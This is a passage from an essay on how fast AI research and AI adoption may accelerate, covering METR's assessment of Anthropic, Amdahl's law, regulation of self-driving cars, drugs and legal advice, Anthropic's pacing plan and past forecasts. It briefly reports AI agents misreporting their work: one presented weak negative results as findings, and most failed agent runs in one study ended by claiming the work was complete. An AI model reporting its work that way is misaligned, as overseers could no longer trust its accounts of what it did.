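The generations in the middle column come faster and faster until something else stops them, while progress in the right-hand column slows down even though AI does more of the research every year.

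### The loop through customers

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a loop in which developers release a product, see how it fails in use, and fix it, at a pace set by the outside world. Cotra and Narayanan discuss this loop in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, using the examples of self-driving cars and agents that book travel. A company releases a booking agent, and people try it on cheap trips. It fails in ways nobody foresaw, perhaps by booking a connection through a country where the traveller needs a visa. The developers fix that, people trust the agent with more expensive trips, and new failures appear.

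Cotra pointed out that this delays progress in two ways. Developers have to wait for the failures to happen, and many people don't want to be test subjects while developers fix the bugs. Training a new model in half the time does little to shorten either delay.

In AI research, though, the developer is also the customer. If Claude ruins an experiment at Anthropic, someone there can find out the same day, and the damage is usually a few wasted hours of computing time. So Narayanan and Kapoor's loop can run quickly inside an AI company, even though it is slow in medicine.

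An AI that has learned from that experience will be good at AI research, but not necessarily at other jobs, such as running a hospital ward. Forecasters with short timelines must also assume that the automated researchers will find a way for AI to learn other jobs from much less experience. Amodei thinks skills already carry over substantially from tasks a computer can check to tasks it can't. If they carry over less than he thinks, AI research could speed up while a lack of real-world experience still held AI back in most other jobs.

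### Speeding up part of a job

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, explains why automating the coding isn't enough. If AI does a share *p* of a job *s* times faster, the whole job goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. A 100-day research project might involve 40 days of writing code, 30 of waiting for experiments to run, and 30 of deciding what to try and interpreting the results, so it would still take 60 days even if the coding were instant.

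| What AI speeds up | Length of project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, tenfold | 64 days | 1.6 times |
| Coding, until it takes no time | 60 days | 1.7 times |
| Coding and deciding, both tenfold | 37 days | 2.7 times |
| Coding and deciding, until they take no time | 30 days | 3.3 times |

Making very fast coding instant saves only four more days. The large gains come when AI can also make the decisions, and after that the company is waiting for its chips.

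The law assumes that the company keeps doing the same project in the same way. Researchers who can get code with almost no effort can use more of it to save whatever is scarce, for instance by rewriting an experiment so that it needs half as many chips. The true limit is therefore probably looser than the one in the table, but there is still a limit.

Amodei cited Amdahl's law in February, when he told Patel that coding models gave "maybe, I don't know, a 15-20%" overall speed-up, compared with perhaps 5% six months earlier. He was guessing aloud and described no method. He also said that AI was already writing 90% of the lines of code at Anthropic. The two figures are compatible because engineers on the 100-day project would still have to specify the code, test it and set up the machines to run it. A speed-up of 15 to 20% would shorten that project by 13 to 17 days.

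Patel asked why the company with the best coding model didn't pull ahead for good if AI helped so much. Amodei replied that a 5% gain had been too small to notice and that the advantage was only now starting to build up. He added that some rivals were using Anthropic's models too.

### What Anthropic's own figures measure

Anthropic reported in its securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, which shows how little delay there is in adopting AI inside an AI company. But a compiler also writes nearly all the instructions a computer runs, so the percentage doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done.

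Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* reported that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It warned that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. METR researchers found in March that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests. Even so, Thomas Kwa argued in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise in code implies that coding agents alone more than double what an individual researcher gets done.

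Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads is more direct evidence. Patel reports that the share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, though Claude models supplied the ratings behind the estimate and people still supervised the work. Benjamin Todd extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Six months of data is little to base such a forecast on, and a company presumably hands over the easiest quarter of its research first. By Amdahl's law, the work that remains unautomated would limit how much research as a whole speeds up.

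### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment is better evidence because outsiders made it and it covers the models the research produced. METR takes no payment for such work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The equivalent of two or three full-time staff worked at the company from mid-August to late October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use, as well as test scores for unreleased models.

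The main measure is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index for Anthropic's models has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

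METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It was much less sure of its guess that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, and thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It also saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and the benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks, the kind AI does best.

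Still, the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The internal models' scores make it hard to argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged pace, as the released models alone could have suggested.

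Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubling would imply for the researchers themselves. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. AI improves through more computing power and through better methods. If each contributes half of normal progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double (0.5 + 1.5 = 2).
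2. Better methods come from researchers' work and from experiments. If these matter equally and the supply of experiments doesn't speed up, the researchers have to work 3 × 3 = 9 times as fast to triple the output.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after some months the researchers need a still larger boost.

Using a range of assumptions, Cotra estimates that AI research could speed up about tenfold, though with a lot of uncertainty. At that speed, researchers would make about ten days' worth of progress each day.

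Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold boost, which seems to confirm this. But in May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff, partly because it was small and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Cotra calculates that the overall gain of 15 to 20% that Amodei guessed in February would require researchers to work almost twice as fast. Either the boost grew about fivefold in eight months, or at least one of the numbers is badly wrong.

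The same calculation can count against an explosion. If researchers work ten times as fast but progress has only doubled, experiments and computing power are already limiting progress a great deal. Cotra nevertheless thinks the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

### Two rejected papers

Most tests of AI research give the agent a number to improve, such as the time it takes to train a small model. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead used the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question and write its own paper. It had $3,000 to spend on AI models, extra computing power for experiments, and access to the web. The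 researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

The human graders rejected both of the agent's papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had done all the engineering without help, and its first ideas closely resembled those of the human researchers. But it tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. It gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of its budget for AI models unspent. Over dozens of rounds, AI reviewers never accepted its drafts and raised many of the objections the human graders later made, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats.

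Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. The study covered only two papers, too few to estimate a success rate. The graders also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. Blind review has faults as well. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Still, bias alone is unlikely to explain scores as low as the ones here.

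A bigger limitation is that both models are older than today's leading ones, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with newer systems. But in November, Epoch AI found similar trouble with open-ended research in its staff-work tests, which included Claude Fable 5.2, so the weakness hasn't disappeared.

These results are compatible with METR's. Anthropic can improve its models faster by having people choose the questions and discard the bad results while AI does the engineering. For a much larger speedup, AI would have to take over those human tasks too, but it isn't yet reliable at judging even its own work. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), 641 of 849 failed runs by ten models in the Claude Code system ended with a message that the work was complete. A company that ran a thousand such agents would need many people to check which ones had succeeded.

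If Patel is right that AI companies mainly want measurable results, they might not need all the judgement that a good paper requires.

### Erdil's case for longer timelines

In the November debate that Patel hosted, Erdil said he and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about the "software-only singularity". He meant a loop in which ever better AIs get so much more out of an AI company's fixed pool of chips and roughly fixed amount of real-world data that perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. He put the chance of this at 10 to 20% over the next three years, while Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not.

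Since 2025, Erdil has given several reasons for his doubts. A researcher's job includes messy work that coding tests don't measure, so automating it may not be much easier than automating other computer work. Experiments also need chips, and a million brilliant AI researchers would have to share the same supply. Many of the most useful advances in method seem to work only in very large models. If so, researchers can't find them through cheap experiments on small ones.

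He expects progress to speed up sharply by another route. AI first takes over work throughout the economy, the economy grows much faster, and the extra output pays for more chips, data and robots, which lead to better AI. On this route, AI has to spread through the economy before progress speeds up, so slow adoption by firms delays more capable AI.

Erdil's median of 2040 is for full automation, which is harder than automating research. He gives a lot of weight to Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, and vice versa. Animals evolved to see and move over hundreds of millions of years, while people have had hardly any time to evolve an ability to do algebra. Erdil therefore expects AI's advantage in speed and cost to shrink as it moves from calculation to work that involves many steps, images and physical objects. By the end of 2027,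 he expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and robots that do simple chores such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. Those robots would still be far from able to do harder physical work such as rewiring an old house.

Kokotajlo replied that AI companies seemed close to fully automating their research. He thought it slightly more likely than not that they would do so in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. Progress would then probably accelerate a lot, and AI's current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than a person to learn something, would "melt away relatively quickly". He was assuming that nobody would slow the companies down substantially.

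This is a better answer to the objection about messy work than to the one about chips. Automated researchers might well find methods that need less data, but testing those methods would still take computing power. METR's report doesn't resolve the objection about chips either, because Anthropic's computing power kept growing throughout the period METR studied. Nobody has yet observed what happens when AI research speeds up on a fixed stock of chips.

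Erdil has nonetheless moved towards short timelines. In 2025 he gave about a 10% chance that progress in methods would become ten times faster within ten years without much more computing power. He now gives up to about a 20% chance of a similar event within three years. He still disagrees with Kokotajlo, so if both learned that firms would take five years longer than expected to adopt AI, Erdil should push back much of his forecast, while Kokotajlo could leave most of his unchanged.

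### Chips, power and customers' money

An AI company can't make its own chips or connect itself to the grid. AI might improve a chip's design in an afternoon, but building the factory and the power lines would still take years.

The industry's planned growth may also run into these limits soon. The 300 gigawatts of capacity that Amodei expects in 2029 would, if run constantly, use around 2,600 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than half of what the United States uses now. If utilities, permits or chip factories can't keep up, AI companies will have less computing power than short timelines often assume, however good their automated researchers are.

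A chip shortage matters less for the next year or two, because an AI company can take chips away from its customers and use them for research. It would lose revenue, but a company that believed it was months from superintelligence might accept the loss.

Over a longer period, slow adoption could delay even the internal loop, because somebody has to pay for it. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a flywheel in which revenue buys computing power. He calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026 when he wrote. Businesses have to keep buying more to sustain that growth, but hospitals and courts don't have to reorganise. Programmers alone have bought a great deal. Investors can also pay in advance for as long as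 they expect the revenue to come.

Cotra's arithmetic gives a rough idea of what would happen if customers and investors lost interest in AI. Progress now runs at 2, double its pace before AI began to help, with better methods contributing 1.5 and growth in computing power 0.5. If computing power stopped growing, the pace would initially drop to 1.5, still 50% faster than before AI began to help. It would then slow further, because each new idea is harder to find than the last and researchers would have no extra chips for testing. A collapse in spending would hardly affect a forecast of superintelligence in 2027, but it could push a forecast of 2032 back by years.

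## How far law and government slow AI down

Governments can delay the use of AI in cars, hospitals and law firms, and they can also delay the training of new models. A delay in training postpones both new capabilities and their impact, while a delay in use mostly postpones only the impact. People who expect AI to spread slowly are usually thinking of delays in use, and some assume that official procedures limit how fast AI can spread, however capable it becomes.

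Whether better AI would shorten an official delay depends on the reason for the delay. If officials are waiting for evidence that a system is safe, a better system might provide it sooner. If the system does not work well enough yet, a better one would end the delay. The only case in which better AI makes no difference is where the law forbids a use however good the AI is.

### Self-driving cars

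In 2004 DARPA, the American military's research agency, offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross 142 miles of desert. No vehicle got past the eighth mile. Five finished a similar course the next year, and in 2009 Google hired some of the engineers for the project that became Waymo. Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in part of Phoenix in 2020 and won permission to charge for them throughout San Francisco in 2023. It began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025.

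Law explains little of the delay in driverless cars before 2020. Arizona welcomed them from 2015 and imposed very few requirements, yet Waymo took five more years to open its service there because the cars couldn't drive well enough, even in dry weather on wide roads. California's separate permits for testing, carrying passengers and charging fares probably added some delay after 2020.

By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Its study of its own product deserves some suspicion, but the true reduction could be well below 82% and still be large.

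Deaths are harder to judge. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so 270 million miles of ordinary driving would involve about three deaths, which is too few to show reliably whether driverless cars kill fewer people. Waymo can find out only by driving more miles, which takes time even if every state gives permission.

On 5 November, three driverless Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones, as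 they had in May. Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

Waymo stopped its freeway rides everywhere the same day, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order does not apply. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was the second time that year it had halted freeway rides in California over safety (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). City rides continued, as did freeway tests with a specialist at the wheel. The ban has no end date, and the department will lift it when Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

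Kapoor and colleagues give resistance to self-driving cars, despite their better safety record, as an example of protecting the status quo for its own sake. That may be true of some of the opposition, but it doesn't fit this ban. A car that drives into roadworks lacks an ability it needs, and a good average over millions of miles, mostly on city streets, is little evidence otherwise. The law delayed the cars only because of this failure.

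The department was able to impose the ban five days after the second incident because it already had the power to change Waymo's permit. California had taken years to grant the permissions it partly withdrew that week.

### Clinical trials

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process. He attributes part of that time to regulators' pessimistic assumption that candidates often don't work and often have serious safety problems, which leads them to require many stages of testing.

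Amodei thinks AI could soon replace some of those steps. It might predict whether a compound is toxic, which would reduce the need to test it on several animal species. It might also choose doses more accurately, or simulate a control group so that the trial needs fewer volunteers. He wants regulators to decide now what proof they would accept for such methods. Otherwise companies will have to keep running tests for years after they become unnecessary.

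Better drugs would also shorten trials under the present rules. By a standard rule of thumb, the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect. If a trial needs 256 patients in each group to detect a modest improvement, a trial of a drug with twice the effect needs only 64.

Trials that need fewer patients can recruit faster, but some waits remain. A trial of a drug meant to prevent heart attacks over five years has to last five years, unless regulators accept an earlier sign such as lower cholesterol. Rare side effects also limit how small a trial can be. However well the drug works, about 3,000 patients have to take it for a 95% chance that at least one will have a side effect that affects one in 1,000.

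Most of the seven or eight years is therefore spent gathering safety evidence that can currently come only from testing in people, and the law adds to the delay by requiring some tests that may not be needed. No AI model yet predicts a patient's response well enough to replace a trial. If someone builds one, the law will cause most of the delay, and reform could then remove years at once.

### Legal advice

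Most American states let only licensed lawyers give legal advice, which roughly means applying the law to a particular person's problem. A company can sell tenants a general guide to eviction, but it may be practising law without a licence if it sells them an AI's opinion on whether their own eviction notice is valid.

This is the clearest case of delay caused by law. The rule applies however good the advice is, so an AI that was right more often than any lawyer would still break it. Kapoor and colleagues cite these bans, too, as protecting the status quo.

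Problems with early AI products gave plenty of support to the licensing rule. DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", agreed in 2024 to pay $193,000 to settle a Federal Trade Commission complaint. The commission said the company had never tested whether its chatbot did as well as a human lawyer. Courts have also fined lawyers for citing cases that an AI had made up. But a licensing rule stays in force even after the weakness that justified it has gone, unlike California's freeway ban, which ends when the cars improve.

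In practice, nobody stops a tenant from showing an eviction notice to a general chatbot and asking what to do. The ban on practicing law without a license mainly holds back companies that would sell such advice and take responsibility for it, so it probably delays a fall in legal fees more than it delays the use of AI for legal help. States can also change their rules. Arizona has let people who aren't lawyers own law firms since 2021, and Utah began letting companies try out otherwise forbidden legal services in 2020.

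### Adoption without permission

Car services, drugs and legal advice need official permission before anyone can sell them, but an electricity company doesn't usually need a licence to add AI to the software that runs its grid. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) conclude in *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that AI adoption in American critical infrastructure is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. They write that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks, and that few guardrails have emerged.

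They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. The stakes are higher now. A faulty model at a bank may only send an unneeded fraud alert, but a faulty control system at a utility could cut off power or water. They want safeguards soon, before utilities depend on AI so heavily that changing course costs too much.

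This counts somewhat against the view that people adopt AI slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous. Power and water companies are among the most heavily regulated businesses in the country, but much of that regulation concerns prices and reliability. They can often add software to a system they already run, as hospitals did when they switched on Epic's sepsis tool. However, adoption can be slow and still get ahead of safeguards if the safeguards develop even more slowly. The study is better evidence that official caution is uneven than that utilities will soon let AI run the grid alone.

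### Covid vaccines

Officials can also grant permission quickly when the law requires it. Scientists published the genome of the Covid virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. The fastest previous vaccine, for mumps in the 1960s, took about four years. Amodei estimates that the Covid vaccines reached everyone in about a year and a half.

Covid-19 vaccines still went through trials, but companies ran stages side by side that they would normally have run one after another, and regulators reviewed the data as it arrived. Governments ordered doses and paid for factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work, so companies could take risks that would usually have been too expensive. Regulators gave emergency authorisation after a median of about two months' follow-up, with monitoring to continue afterwards.

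Much of the speed came from circumstances that no official controlled. Researchers had worked on messenger RNA for decades and had already studied related coronaviruses. The virus was also spreading so fast that the trials finished early. Pfizer's trial had about 43,000 volunteers, but its result depended on the 170 who fell ill, 162 of whom had received a placebo. If the disease had been rare, the company might have waited years for that many cases.

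AI could create similar pressure in medicine if it produced something obviously valuable. It would be hard to make patients wait seven years for a pill that cured most cases of a common cancer, especially if another country had approved it. AIDS patients won faster approval of promising drugs in the United States without a sudden global emergency, though it took them years of protest. Hundreds of moderately useful drug candidates would create less pressure, and they would compete for the same hospitals, volunteers and officials. Amodei expects AI to "simply jam or overload" the present system unless governments reform it.

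In most other fields, governments would face less pressure to move quickly than they did during the pandemic, when thousands of people died every day and nearly every government wanted the same product. Slow approval of AI legal advice costs people money, but nobody tallies the losses daily, and the lawyers who would lose work are well placed to defend the rule that restricts it. If an AI system caused a disaster, however, voters would probably demand that officials restrict AI quickly.

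### Lawmaking on a short timeline

Slow lawmaking also makes it harder for governments to control AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei warned that powerful AI might be one or two years away and recommended starting with transparency laws. Companies would disclose their safety practices, and legislators could use those disclosures to write stricter rules later.

In Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, Shakeel Hashim objected that this plan did not fit Amodei's own dates. California passed SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, in September 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Hashim therefore saw no reason to expect binding rules in less than a year.

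The criticism is right that the whole process took three years, but SB 53 itself passed less than nine months after a state senator introduced it in January 2025. Much of the earlier time went into deciding whether to act at all, and the governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. A legislature that agrees on what it wants can therefore act much faster than the record suggests, but a forecaster can't assume that it will agree.

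By June, Amodei had moved most of the way towards Hashim's position. He compared AI and politics to the hobbits and Treebeard, a tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He argued that the risks were now clear enough for binding rules modelled on those for aircraft. He worried that even governments' early steps were at least a year behind the technology.

In November he went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for legislation, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

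- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release.
- The government or licensed testers would examine the models, with power to block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- Companies would wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
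- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security had kept pace.

These powers fit Amodei's dates much better than transparency alone, but Congress still has to grant them. If it received a bill in January 2027 and moved as fast as California did with SB 53, the bill would become law in September. An agency would then have to hire staff and write tests. If Lifland and colleagues are right to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027, the rules might well come too late to affect it.

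### How fast officials have moved

The federal government has so far relied on promises. Six companies have signed the AI accord that the White House unveiled on 29 September. That day, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

The accord had no dates until December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies then agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force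 sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The European Union has chosen binding law and taken much longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the Act came into force in August 2024. Its rules for high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. They have been postponed to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

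| Official action | Counted from | Counted to | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's freeway ban | Second Waymo incident, November 2026 | Ban | 5 days |
| White House accord | Unveiling, September 2026 | First deadlines, December 2026 | 3 months |
| First Covid vaccine | Published genome, January 2020 | British authorisation, December 2020 | 11 months |
| California's SB 53 | Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | Passage, September 2025 | 34 months |
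| EU rules for high-risk AI | Proposal, April 2021 | Revised start date, December 2027 | 80 months |

These times are only a rough guide because the starting points differ. Officials seem to act fastest when they already have the power they need or when they ask for voluntary commitments. New binding rules take years. At the roughly doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, even the three months between the accord and its first deadlines were enough for about six months of progress at the old rate.

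A slow legislature can therefore lengthen or shorten the diffusion lag. Where the law already requires permission, as with drugs, slow reform keeps AI out. But a slow bill leaves companies free to keep using AI if no rule exists yet. The EU's postponement, for example, gives them more time to use AI in hiring before the new duties apply.

### When politics moves the capability date

Anthropic has begun to slow its own AI development without waiting for a law. It postponed the first main stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using it to make later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this wait is shorter than the 60 to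 90 days Amodei recommends, and that Anthropic may lengthen it.

Amodei (2026) argued in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Gould and Bostock (2026) argue in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the waiting period would add much less time than that. They tested it in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model, where a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days.

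The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose a new model would make research 25% faster. Work that takes 60 days with the old model would take 48 with the new one, so a 60-day wait delays the company by only 12 days. If the new model would triple the speed of research, the same wait delays it by 40 days. A waiting period therefore slows a company more when each model is a bigger improvement on the last, which is roughly what Amodei wants.

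Gould and Bostock's figures come from one model of takeoff and cover only the waiting period. Amodei's fifth principle could cause a much longer delay, since a company that couldn't make its next model safe enough would have to stop until it could. He still calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable". In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) thinks Anthropic should stop altogether, and compares its offer to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 85 kilometres an hour instead of 90.

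A delay at one company postpones a new capability only until a rival catches up. If Anthropic were on track to build a system in October 2027 and a competitor in December, a six-month wait at Anthropic would delay the first such system by two months. American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). A law would cover every American company, but not Chinese ones.

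It is uncertain whether Congress will pass a national AI law. Democrats take control of both houses in January, according to Parekh, and Lotz reports growing calls for new restrictions, but President Trump could veto a bill. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and let states go further in most areas, so a company might face a strict rule in California before a national one exists.

Forecasters need to account for the chance that governments or companies will slow AI development. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that AI able to automate its own research will exist by the end of 2027 if nobody interferes, and a 25% chance of a sharp slowdown. The forecaster also thinks two thirds of such slowdowns would delay a 2027 arrival to a later year. If a slowdown is equally likely whether progress is fast or slow, the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 falls from 60% to 50%.

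But people are more likely to demand a slowdown when progress is fast and frightening. If slowdowns happened only when the AI would otherwise have arrived by the forecast date, the chance of it arriving by then would fall to about 43%. A forecast that assumes nobody slows development, such as Lifland and colleagues', is therefore higher than the chance once possible slowdowns are counted. The gap could be widest for the shortest timelines, if officials have the power to act before the AI arrives.

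## How past forecasts have turned out

Expecting institutions to change slowly should help a forecaster predict jobs and economic growth, but not test scores, because a model can be tested without any institution changing. Revenue falls in between, since customers have to buy the product but don't have to reorganise. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* quotes Patel's summary that models were becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted. The forecasts that have come due mostly fit his summary, except on revenue, which grew faster than almost anyone expected.

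### Test scores

In October 2026 Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts by superforecasters, the general public, AI experts, the heads of AI companies and himself. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Experts did better but still underestimated it, while company heads were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company heads expected within six months took between six and 18 months.

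One of the largest forecasting errors was on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Todd forecast that the best AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Todd thinks he partly misread how such scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% has been about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so steady progress from 4% would lead next to something like 8%, rather than 6%.

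Forecasts about open problems were less accurate. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences, the median date for AI solving something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. A year later, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who predicted it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

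These mistakes aren't evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because they never expected institutions to keep AI models' test scores low. People who forecast low scores on FrontierMath usually did so because they doubted the models' abilities, which is also why Patel used to expect long timelines.

People who already expected fast progress did much better. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast how AI would score on a set of tests by the end of 2025. Most were fairly junior, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Their median forecasts were close on most tests.

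| Test | Score at the time | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

OpenAI's o3 model raised some of the starting scores while the survey was open, including FrontierMath's, which rose to 24%. This made forecasting easier for a few respondents than it appears from the table.

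Epoch AI also compared people who expected such machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The first group forecast higher scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate, and the second group's slight lead could easily be chance. This comparison is the closest thing to a direct test of whether long timelines go with better forecasts, but it includes hardly anyone who expects AI to take several decades, since nine in ten of the 421 people expected the machines by 2040.

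### Superforecasters and specialists

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 tournament with 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons. The outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions are now known. Four of these questions concerned AI, and the table shows how likely each group had considered the actual results.

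| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on competition mathematics (MATH) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on reading long texts (QuALITY) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups were badly surprised, the superforecasters more so. Over all 38 questions, though, they were almost equally accurate.

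The climate questions help explain why. In 2024, plants that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes worldwide, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from specialists. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. The specialists were more optimistic about both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for machines that have to be financed, licensed and built. Two climate questions are very little evidence, but they suggest that caution has been more warranted about physical industry than about software.

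Individual forecasters also did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue.

The institute's newer panel of experts has also underestimated AI progress. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that the set contained only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. A few more solutions could therefore raise the score a lot, but Todd gives the best result for the end of 2025 as 53%, which is too high to explain by one lucky solution.

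### Revenue

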